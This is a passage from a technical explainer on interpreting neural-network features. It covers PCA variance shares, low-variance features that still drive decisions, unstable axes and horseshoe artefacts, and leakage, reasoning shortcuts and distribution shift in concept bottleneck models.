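Suppose one learned feature is 1 for chair A facing left, 3 for chair A facing right, 5 for chair B facing left and 11 for chair B facing right. The overall mean is 5. The chairs average 2 and 8, 3 below and 3 above the mean, so style has a variance of 9. The two directions average 3 and 7, so viewpoint has a variance of 4. Adding both effects to the mean misses each value by 1, so the remainder has a variance of 1. Style explains 9/14 of the variance, or 64%, viewpoint 29% and the remainder 7%. The remainder depends on the combination of style and viewpoint,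 here because turning changes the feature more for chair B than for chair A.

The next table gives the shares in per cent for pool5, fc6 and fc7, in that order. All figures are averages over the five kinds of object, and "Viewpoint" is also averaged over the rotation, position and size experiments.

| Network | Viewpoint | Style | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.4 → 19.4 → 15.6 | 28.2 → 40.3 → 49.4 | 45.0 → 40.3 → 35.0 |
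| Places | 26.8 → 21.4 → 17.8 | 26.8 → 39.1 → 49.4 | 46.8 → 39.5 → 32.9 |
| VGG | 21.2 → 16.4 → 12.3 | 26.4 → 44.3 → 56.2 | 52.4 → 39.3 → 31.5 |

The share of variance due to viewpoint falls from layer to layer in all three networks, while the share due to style roughly doubles. A simpler experiment with a black rectangle on white gave the same pattern in AlexNet. Between pool5 and fc7, the share due to the rectangle's position fell from 49.8% to 33.9%, and the share due to its proportions rose from 9.5% to 37.0%. With real photographs of 80 objects from 41 viewpoints each, the shares changed in the same direction, but less.

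The results for colour show an effect of training. In fc7, object colour explained 24.0% of the variance in AlexNet and 34.9% in Places, and background colour explained 14.4% and 35.1%. The two networks have the same architecture, so the difference must come from what they learned or from chance variation between training runs. Aubry and Russell suggest that colour is more informative about the type of scene than about the type of object. They didn't include an untrained network, so the study doesn't show how much of the general pattern across layers comes from the architecture. For lighting, they plot the components but don't report a share of variance in the main tables.

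These shares depend on the range of each factor but not, as Aubry and Russell note, on how densely that range is sampled. Using shades of grey instead of 125 colours would probably have made colour look less important. The type of image also matters. With a coloured square on a coloured background, the background explained about twice as much variance as the square in AlexNet's fc7, whereas with rendered objects the object's colour explained more.

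A layer may still hold information about a factor when that factor's share of the variance falls. Aubry and Russell matched photographs of chairs to rendered views by the similarity of their embeddings. The matched view was within 20 degrees of the correct angle for 60% of the photographs with pool5, 39% with fc6 and 26% with fc7, compared with about 11% for guessing. But their similarity measure, the dot product, also gives more weight to directions with large variance, so a probe trained to predict the angle might have done much better on fc7.

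Controlled images make components easier to name. If most armchairs in a photograph catalogue face left and most office chairs face right, a component that separates the two groups could stand for style or direction, and inspecting the photographs would not show which. Rendering every chair from every side removes this correlation, and averaging over the chairs at each viewpoint then removes the effect of style. When Aubry and Russell applied PCA directly to the rendered images, the plot mixed style with viewpoint and was hard to interpret. When they applied it to the averages $F_{\text{view}}$, only viewpoint could separate the points. They then projected photographs onto the same axes, with similar results.

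### A large component that the decision ignores

Even a component with a certain name can be irrelevant to the decision. Suppose an encoder outputs two independent features, the brightness of the background with a variance of 9 and the sharpness of a lesion's edge with a variance of 1. A lesion is malignant if its edge is less sharp than average, whatever the background. The covariance matrix and its eigenvalues are

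$$C=\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda_1=9,\quad \lambda_2=1.$$

The first component is brightness, which accounts for 90% of the variance but carries no information about the label, so benign and malignant lesions are evenly mixed in a plot of its scores. An analyst who keeps only "the components that explain 90% of the variance" therefore discards the second component, the only feature that predicts the label. A decision tree trained on brightness alone can do no better than guess, even though a single condition on the second component would classify every lesion correctly.

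In real measurements, too, a variable can show up mainly in the later principal components. *Noninvasive Temperature Measurements in Tissue-Simulating Phantoms Using a Solid-State Near-Infrared Sensor* applied PCA to 700 infrared spectra of seven artificial tissue samples at five temperatures. The first component barely correlated with temperature, but the second to fifth all correlated significantly with it.

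Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether training prevents this by strengthening the features that a network needs. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, they used networks that needed two features equally. In the simplest case, a small network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to output two facts about them: an easy one, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. The network learned to output both facts perfectly, even for inputs it was not trained on.

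The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last layer before the output each fact explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same experiments, reports over 50% for the easy fact and around 5% for the hard one. In a plot of the first two components, the points formed two clusters that matched the easy fact exactly, and the hard fact was not visible. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network's output was still perfectly accurate on the easy fact but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard fact began to recover only when they kept at least four components.

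The researchers could reverse the network's answer about one fact, without affecting the other, by shifting the embedding along the direction for that fact. The hard fact needed the smaller shift, so its small share did not mean that it had a weak effect on the output.

The researchers traced the imbalance to two causes. One is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more variance. Training on the hard fact first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other is that there are several ways to work out whether a sum is odd, each with its own intermediate steps, which spreads the computation over more directions. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained on the hard fact first and also counted the variance of every pattern of its four inputs.

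Features present in 10% of the inputs also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to training, which includes fewer examples of rare features. But part of the difference follows from how variance is calculated. If a feature is present in a share $q$ of inputs and moves the embedding by a distance $d$ when present, its variance is $q(1-q)d^2$. That is $0.25d^2$ for the common feature and $0.09d^2$ for the rare one, even if the network separates both equally well.

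These biases can vary with the network and the task, so an analyst can't correct for them by assuming that easy features always look too large. In one test, convolutional networks had to report the colour, texture and shape of an object in an artificial image. Colour, which a single pixel can reveal, dominated the last pooling layer of plain networks, while shape dominated in ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, although both kinds of network learned colour first. Shape no longer dominated in the ResNets when each image had three objects and each question had only two possible answers. All these networks were small and the data artificial, so the size of the bias in a medical encoder is unknown.

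The later paper warns of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study features that are easy to detect and overlook others that matter. Interventions only partly help, because researchers usually intervene on features that PCA or a similar method has already identified. But ignoring variance altogether and treating all directions as equally important would mean interpreting a lot of noise, since only two directions affected the output in the small network.

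For a pipeline with a small decision tree, the analyst can rank the components by how much they affect the tree's decisions. For each component, the analyst replaces its scores with their mean, rebuilds the embedding and counts how many decisions change, which takes little work. In the lesion example, the count would be zero for brightness. This method tests one component at a time, so it can miss a property spread over many components that each change few decisions alone.

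### Axes that turn, stretch and depend on the sample

When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the data hardly determine the directions of their axes. If the variances along two directions are $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, a chance covariance $c$ between them turns the axes by an angle $\theta$, with

$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2c}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}.$$

In a sample of 200 inputs, a typical chance covariance between directions with variances of 1.1 and 1.0 is 0.074, which rotates the principal axes by 28 degrees. For variances of 9 and 1, the typical rotation is only 1.5 degrees. Names for the two close components would therefore change from sample to sample, though the plane containing them may be stable. Repeating the PCA on random halves of the data shows which axes stay in place. Some analysts rotate the axes on purpose. *vividRGB* (2026) offers a varimax rotation of 16 components, a standard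 method for finding axes on which each weight is either large or close to zero. These axes can be easier to name, but they are no longer in order of variance.

Scaling matters just as much. *DINOv3* reports that a few learned features reached exceptionally large values in all images, and that removing them after training made little difference to performance. Centring removes the mean of such a feature but not its variance. A feature with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 10 still has a variance of 100, as much as 100 features with a variance of 1 combined. The paper recommends using the features after the network's final normalisation, which shrinks these values.

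Dividing every learned feature by its standard deviation would also prevent this, but it gives a feature that contains only faint noise as much weight as any other. In the lesion example, brightness and sharpness would each have a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues would be equal and the axes could point in any direction. An analyst should therefore run the PCA both with and without standardising, and distrust a component that appears in only one version.

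The components also depend on which inputs the analyst collects. If a hospital photographed every lesion against the same background, the variance of brightness might fall from 9 to 0.5, and sharpness would become the first component, with 67% of the variance, even though the encoder had not changed. *DINO-Tok* (2025) shows a similar effect within a single photograph. Channel 755 dominated the first component for the whole picture, channel 616 for a crop around an eye, and channel 219 for a crop of a finger.

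### Arcs and waves from smooth data

A single property can fill several components when the embedding changes smoothly but not along a straight line. Let $s$ run from 0 to 1, for example from an early to a late stage of a disease, and suppose that inputs at nearby stages have similar embeddings. If the similarity depends only on how far apart two stages are, the scores on the first two components are roughly proportional to

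$$\cos(\pi s)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos(2\pi s)=2\cos^2(\pi s)-1.$$

The second component is the square of the first, apart from constants, so the points form an arc. Early and late stages lie together at one end of the second axis, and middle stages at the other. This axis depends only on the stage, so the grouping is not evidence that early and late cases share some other feature.

*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) uses a method closely related to PCA to analyse such curves in votes from the 2005 United States House of Representatives. It shows that the curves arise when the data have a hidden order, such as politicians' positions from left to right, and the similarities are informative only for close neighbours.

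Further components add faster waves. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes these "phantom oscillations", which can appear in PCA even when the data contain no oscillation. Noise, smoothness over time or space, and small misalignments can cause them. They are recognisable because each component has its own frequency and the slower waves explain more variance. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's work, which drew attention to the problem, and caution that PCA optimises a particular statistic, so its result need not match the most intuitive explanation.

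Misalignment is a particular concern for convolutional networks that process signals. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) works out its effect for recordings of neurons. Suppose every channel $i$ follows the same signal $u(t)$ with its own strength $a_i$ and a small shift $\tau_i$. Then

$$x_i(t)=a_i\,u(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i\,u(t)+a_i\tau_i\,u'(t).$$

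In a heartbeat network, two filters may detect the same spike, one three samples later than the other. PCA over time would then find a second component that looks like a measure of the spike's slope, even if the decision module never uses such a measure. Aligning the channels first, as for cross-correlation, removes most of this component.

Aubry and Russell's plots should be read with the same caution. A chair that turns through a full circle returns to its first view, so any encoder with smooth responses, trained or not, will place the views on a closed loop. The loop alone therefore does not show that training produced a representation of angle. Aubry and Russell also found that it took about 20 components to explain 95% of the variance in the embeddings of uniformly coloured images, although colour has only three dimensions, so the number of components is a poor measure of how many properties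 an encoder represents.

Some regular patterns are not artefacts. *From Neurons to Neutrons* trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei and found that the first two principal components of the learned vectors for proton numbers separated even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness can't explain this split, because it would have put neighbouring numbers side by side. In less obvious cases, the analyst can repeat the PCA on an untrained network, or on equally smooth random data, and check whether the same shapes appear.

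Curved data are one reason many researchers plot embeddings with t-SNE or UMAP. Both methods keep close neighbours close but distort long distances, so the size of a cluster and the gap between two clusters have no reliable meaning. *Visual Interpretation of DNN-based Acoustic Models using Deep Autoencoders* (Grósz and Kurimo, 2020) compared distances in such plots with the original distances in a speech-recognition network. The correlation for t-SNE was 0.76 in the first layer but only 0.46 in the last, while for UMAP it was about 0.8 in every layer.

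## When the decision is right but the features do not mean what they are called

So far, analysts have looked for names to fit features that a network learned on its own. For a concept bottleneck model, like the Pong agent that followed the enemy's paddle, people choose the concepts first, label the training inputs with them, and train the encoder to output one number for each. The decision module receives only these numbers, so a condition such as "bone spur > 0.5" should mean what it appears to mean.

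A feature may not mean what its name suggests, even when the pipeline's decisions are excellent. Its value can carry information beyond the named concept, which researchers call leakage. If only the final decisions guide the training, the concepts can also end up swapped or inverted. The Boxing pipeline had a mild case of this mismatch, as its "player" kernel sometimes marked the opponent.

### Training an encoder on named concepts

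*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) compares three ways of training such a model. Each input $x$ has labelled concepts $c$ and a correct answer $y$. $L_c$ measures the encoder's errors on the concepts, and $L_y$ measures the error in the final answer.

- *Independent training* fits the encoder $f$ and the decision module $g$ separately. It minimises $\sum L_c(f(x),c)$ for the encoder and $\sum L_y(g(c),y)$ for the decision module, which learns from true concepts but receives predicted ones in use.
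- *Sequential training* fits the encoder in the same way, then fits the decision module to the encoder's outputs by minimising $\sum L_y(g(f(x)),y)$.
- *Joint training* fits both at once by minimising $\sum\,[L_y(g(f(x)),y)+\lambda L_c(f(x),c)]$. A small $\lambda$ lets the encoder neglect the concepts for the sake of the answer.

An ordinary decision tree has no useful gradient, so a pipeline that ends in one normally uses independent or sequential training.

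Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, such as narrowing of the joint space, to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. They also used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes.

| Training | Arthritis, root mean square error | Wrong bird species, % | Wrong bird attributes, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
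| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5 | 9.3 (probe) |

The concepts cost nothing in accuracy on the X-rays, but between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points on the birds.

The design also lets a person intervene by replacing a predicted concept with its true value and rerunning the decision module. Correcting two concepts lowered the arthritis error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with a $\lambda$ of only 0.01, using the true concepts made the predictions slightly worse, so its decision module must have relied on something other than the concepts.

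Koh and colleagues take a low concept error as a sign that the predicted concepts align with the true ones. For the birds, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used majority voting to give all birds of a species the same attributes. An encoder that recognises a crow by its beak can therefore output "black wings" without using the wings. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) computed saliency maps for such models. With both independent and joint training, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. Saliency maps have their own weaknesses, but these maps are what one would expect from the labelling.

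### How a concept carries more than its name

Suppose an encoder outputs a score for "irregular edge", and half of the lesions are malignant whether or not their edges are irregular. The scores are:

| True edge | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Irregular | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The concept score is right for every lesion when rounded to yes or no, and it correlates with the true concept at 0.98. The true concept is useless for the diagnosis, yet a tree that splits the score at 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 diagnoses every lesion correctly, because the difference between 0.62 and 0.68 indicates the diagnosis. A reader would probably take "irregular edge > 0.65" to mean a very irregular edge.

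Features can carry information that their names don't describe even without joint training, which rewards the encoder for helping with the diagnosis. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that this also happens in sequential training. They removed all 4s and 5s from a collection of handwritten digits and trained an encoder to output the probabilities of two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer was always no for both, so the concepts contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network that received only the two probabilities still correctly classified 69% of the test digits as odd or even, compared with 50% for guessing.

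The encoder was never given labels for odd or even. Its probabilities depend on how far an image lies from the concept's boundary, so they preserve some of the differences between images. The output for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with the first principal component of the images, which alone distinguished odd from even in 86% of cases.

Mahinpei and colleagues then used meaningless concepts. They divided the space of all images with random planes, and each concept was which side of one plane an image lay on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even, this time among 0, 1, 6 and 7.

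| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values, % | Accuracy with probabilities, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

With 100 concepts, the probabilities gave an accuracy 14 points higher than the yes-or-no values could. High accuracy with 100 named concepts is therefore poor evidence that the names have anything to do with the task.

A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another experiment, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875 and an accuracy of 75%. That is the highest accuracy possible from those values, because the two concepts agree half of the time, which determines the answer, and a guess is right half of the time when they disagree. The paper incorrectly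 gives the maximum as about 83%. The jointly trained model exceeded 90% accuracy, with an AUC of 0.999. Each of its two concept outputs predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75 and its own with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98, so checking each concept only against its own label would have revealed little of the problem.

Margeloiu and colleagues found the same on the knee X-rays when they trained models with only one of the ten concepts at a time. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of a single concept gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues don't report how accurately these models still predicted their one concept, so the encoders' outputs may have partly stopped representing it. They describe the sequential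 models' results as similar to those from the true concepts, but the sequential models had a lower error for nine of the ten concepts and the same error for the tenth. Because these models used only estimates of the concept values, their lower error suggests a small leak too.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, written $I$, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For concept $i$ with true value $c_i$ and predicted value $\hat c_i$, the concepts-task leakage is

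$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the lesion example, the true edge says nothing about the diagnosis and the score determines it, so CTL is 1. A second measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), compares how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much their true values do.

The pairs of models below show why accuracy cannot replace these measures. The last column gives how far each model's accuracy fell below that of a decision module trained on true concepts when the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value.

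| Data | Model | Concept accuracy, % | Task accuracy, % | Loss with true concepts, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy data | Probabilities | 99.3 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Toy data | Unbounded scores | 99.5 | 99.1 | 30.1 |
| Drawn shapes | $\lambda=5$ | 99.3 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| Drawn shapes | $\lambda=0.5$ | 99.2 | 96.5 | 13.9 |
| Rendered objects | $\lambda=0.1$ | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Rendered objects | $\lambda=0.01$ | 100.0 | 100.0 | 67.4 |

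The last two models appear flawless, but with true concepts one of them would be right only about a third of the time.

Across eight sets of models, CTL's correlation with this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Parisini and colleagues call their measures highly predictive. That is fair for most of the artificial data, but CTL's lowest correlation came from photographs of skin lesions, the only medical data in the study. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, correlated less strongly with the loss than CTL did in all eight sets, but more strongly than ICL did in three of them. Its correlation for skin lesions was −0.06.

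Leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when the concept set was incomplete, and in 7 of 9 when the decision module was too simple for the true rule. The second result was for linear formulas, but a tree limited to a few conditions may also increase leakage. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage without eliminating it, and very high values sometimes increased it again.

A low leakage score does not prove that a model uses its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score (CTL) of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for one that represents each concept by a whole vector, and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. A fourth design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Each result comes from a single training run.

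### What yes-or-no concepts cost

The obvious remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data in which the concepts gave no information about the answer. Accuracy was high when the model used concept probabilities and fell to about 50%, as it should, when they were rounded.

With a decision tree, independent training effectively rounds the encoder's scores. The tree learns from true concept labels, which are all 0 or 1, so standard software sets its thresholds at 0.5, and scores of 0.62 and 0.68 take the same branch. A tree fitted to the encoder's scores can separate them by splitting at 0.65. Rounding still keeps whatever the encoder's mistakes reveal about the diagnosis. If the encoder misses irregular edges mainly in benign lesions, the rounded concept predicts the diagnosis better than the true one does.

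Parisini and colleagues measured how accurate a decision module can be when it receives only true yes-or-no concepts:

| Data | Full set of concepts, % | Reduced set, % |
|---|---|---|
| Toy data (2 of 3 concepts kept) | 100.0 | 78.6 |
| Drawn shapes (3 of 5) | 100.0 | 74.9 |
| Rendered objects (4 of 6) | 100.0 | 65.5 |
| Birds (22 of 112) | 100.0 | 83.6 |
| Skin lesions (10 of 18) | 99.9 | 84.0 |

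Rounding need not lower accuracy when the concepts determine the answer, but here it lowers accuracy by 16 to 35 points when they do not, even before counting the encoder's own mistakes. Jointly trained models with a low $\lambda$ kept nearly their full accuracy with the reduced concept sets, which means that leakage made up for the missing concepts. The perfect score for birds is less impressive than it looks because all birds of a species had the same labels.

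Other remedies limit leakage without rounding. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also predicts each concept's internal representation from the concept itself, which discourages the representation from containing anything else. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) uses boosted trees whose output can be required to only rise or only fall as a concept increases. In the lesion example, this constraint would prevent a tree from calling 0.38 malignant and 0.62 benign, and the best remaining tree would classify 75% of lesions correctly. The leak would be smaller, but accuracy would still be 25 percentage points higher than the true concept allows.

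*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises information about the input that the task does not need. It reports higher accuracy and much less leakage for six kinds of model on three datasets. However, it measured leakage with the Oracle Impurity Score and the related Niche Impurity Score. Parisini and colleagues found that both scores were well above zero even for models with rounded concepts, and that the Niche Impurity Score tended to fall as leakage rose. The reduction therefore needs confirmation with a better measure.

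*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to remove leakage. It argues that real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. It adds that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. The paper considers leakage potentially benign if the model still responds correctly when a person supplies the true concepts, and says training can reward this directly.

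The argument about accuracy is strong, and the table above supports it. The last point is less convincing for a pipeline that ends in a tree. If the concepts are rounded and the tree has no other inputs, the displayed values fully determine its decision, even if the tree is often wrong. Leakage allows two lesions with the same displayed concepts to receive different diagnoses, and the reader cannot tell why.

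### Every decision right and every concept wrong

Leakage adds information to a concept that is otherwise correct. A reasoning shortcut can make the concept itself wrong. Take a staircase light with two switches, which is on when exactly one switch is up. An encoder receives photographs of the switches and outputs two concepts, "switch 1 is up" and "switch 2 is up". The decision module applies the fixed rule $c_1$ XOR $c_2$, which is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1. The only training labels say whether the light was on. Now suppose the encoder inverts both concepts:

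| True positions | Encoder's output | Rule applied to the output | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | off |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | on |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | on |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | off |

Here the encoder gets every concept wrong, although every decision is right. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, formally link such cases to the optima of the training objective. The error is already zero, so more photographs with the same kind of label would not correct the encoder. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, XOR gives the same result when both inputs flip, and addition gives the same sum when two numbers change places. If 1 and 2 occur in training only as 1 + 2 = 3, an encoder can read each as the other and still get every training sum right.

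The number of wrong meanings that training leaves possible depends on the rule, the combinations in the training data, the labels used in training, and how constrained the encoder is. We can count them in the switch example if we assume that the encoder always gives the same output for the same switch positions. The table gives the number of encoders that make no mistakes in training, including the correct one. In the last column, the encoder computes each concept from a picture of the corresponding switch alone.

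| Training | Both concepts from the whole photograph | Each concept from its own switch |
|---|---|---|
| Light labels, all four combinations | 16 | 2 |
| Light labels, but both switches always in the same position | 64 | 4 |
| All four combinations, with concept labels for one of them | 8 | 1 |
| All four combinations, with a second task (are both switches up?) | 4 | 1 |

Restricting the encoder helps most here, since it removes 14 of the 15 shortcuts without extra labels. One labelled combination or a second task then rules out the last one, the double inversion. If the encoder receives the whole photograph, it can still swap the two switches even with the second task, because neither rule depends on their order. These counts cover what is possible, and training may reach some of these encoders far more often than others. If the decision module is also learned, as in the Atari pipelines,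 there is even less protection, because the tree can adapt to whatever meanings the encoder has learned.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, analysed several remedies in theory and in experiments, and concluded that shortcuts are difficult to deal with. One possible remedy is to require that a second network can reconstruct the photograph from the concepts. This excludes an encoder that always outputs 0, but not one that inverts a concept, because an inverted concept contains as much information as a correct one. Marconato and Teso discuss limitations of both reconstruction and concept labels. For example, labels for one concept may not determine what another means.

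An ensemble can reveal a shortcut, though it doesn't remove it. Suppose ten encoders start from different random weights, and six learn the correct meaning while four learn the double inversion. All ten agree about the light, but their average for "switch 1 is up" is 0.6 when the switch is up and 0.4 when it is down. If the encoders agree on the decision but disagree on the concepts, that is a clear warning of a shortcut, which is missing when all ten learn the same inversion.

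Researchers can test remedies on rsbench, a suite of tasks built around shortcuts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) used three of them: MNIST-EvenOdd (handwritten digits), Kand-Logic (artificial images) and BDD-OIA (real driving scenes). Its encoder compares inputs with prototypes of each concept, and the paper reports that the learned concepts improved significantly on all three tasks with very few labels. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, found that how the designer connects the rules to the network is also critical. Scoring an encoder's concepts on such a suite requires known concepts for every test input, which are unavailable for most encoders trained without concept labels.

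### Which check finds which failure

The lesion score that leaks the diagnosis and the two inverted switches call for different checks:

| Check | Leaking edge score | Two inverted switches |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy on similar data | misses it | misses it |
| Correlation with the true concept, keeping the sign | misses it (0.98) | finds it (−1) |
| Squared correlation, or a probe for the concept | misses it | misses it |
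| Leakage scores (CTL and ICL) | find it | miss it |
| True values for all concepts | finds it (accuracy falls from 100% to 50%) | misses it (accuracy stays at 100%) |
| True value for one concept only | finds it | finds it (every decision becomes wrong) |
| Activation map of the concept | may find it, if the cue lies elsewhere | misses it |

A hand-designed measure of edge irregularity would also correlate strongly with the leaking score, so a good match with it does not rule out leakage. For the switches, only the sign shows that a concept is inverted. An analyst who sorts a correlation matrix by absolute value would see the inverted concept ranked first, as a perfect match. A probe can still fit the inverted concept by learning a negative weight. The leakage scores stay at zero because mutual information is the same for a concept and its opposite.

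An intervention that replaces both switch concepts with their true values does not reveal that they were inverted, because the rule gives the same result for two correct inputs as for two inverted ones. Replacing only one leaves the other inverted, which reverses every decision. Testing the concepts one at a time as well as all together takes little work and finds both failures here.

### Why a validated match can fail on new data

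Every check so far compares a feature with a concept on a particular collection of inputs. Suppose a learned feature is the average of two things, $z=(c+b)/2$, where $c$ is +1 for an irregular edge and −1 for a smooth one, and $b$ is +1 or −1 depending on which scanner took the image. Both values of each are equally common. If $\rho$ is the correlation between edge and scanner, the feature correlates with the edge at

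$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

At a hospital where the scanner and the edge agree for 95% of lesions, $\rho$ is 0.9 and $r$ is 0.97, so the feature looks like an excellent measure of the edge. With the same encoder, $r$ is 0.71 at a hospital where the scanner is unrelated to the edge, and 0.22 where the two agree for only 5% of lesions. Feature 983 behaved much like this on the cancer slides, where its match with cell density depended on how the laboratory had preserved the tissue.

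Koh and colleagues tested a change of this kind by pasting the birds from their photographs onto new backgrounds. In training, each species appeared against its own type of background, such as a forest path, and for testing they shuffled the backgrounds. The concept models got the species wrong for 48% to 50% of the birds, compared with 63% for a model without concepts. They explain the advantage by noting that many species share an attribute, so it appears against several backgrounds in training. But the concept models got about 7% of the attributes wrong, or eight per bird, roughly twice as many as the models trained and tested on the original photographs.

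A concept can also stay correct while the decision fails. Suppose a new scanner raises every score in the lesion example by 0.04. The rounded concept is still right for every lesion, and the correlation is still 0.98. But the scores are now 0.36, 0.42, 0.66 and 0.72, so the tree, with its thresholds at 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65, calls every lesion malignant. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can severely impair interventions when the data change, but he regards the wider problem of false cues as common to all neural networks.

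New combinations can expose a mistake that no check on the old data could have found. If both switches were always in the same position during training and validation, an encoder could use switch 1 for both concepts. Both concepts would match their labels perfectly, with the right sign, and every decision would be correct. In a photograph with only one switch up, the two concepts would still be equal, so the rule would wrongly classify the light as off.

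Koh and colleagues caution that a model that has learned a false cue can still have high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set. The most informative inputs are those in which the suspected cue and the concept disagree, so an analyst should report separately how well the feature matches the concept on those inputs. If the scanner and the edge agree in 95% of lesions, a feature that detects only the scanner is right about the edge in those lesions and wrong in the other 5%. A collection of 237 lesions, the size of the Palermo set, would contain only about 12 such cases, so the analyst may need to collect more of them deliberately.
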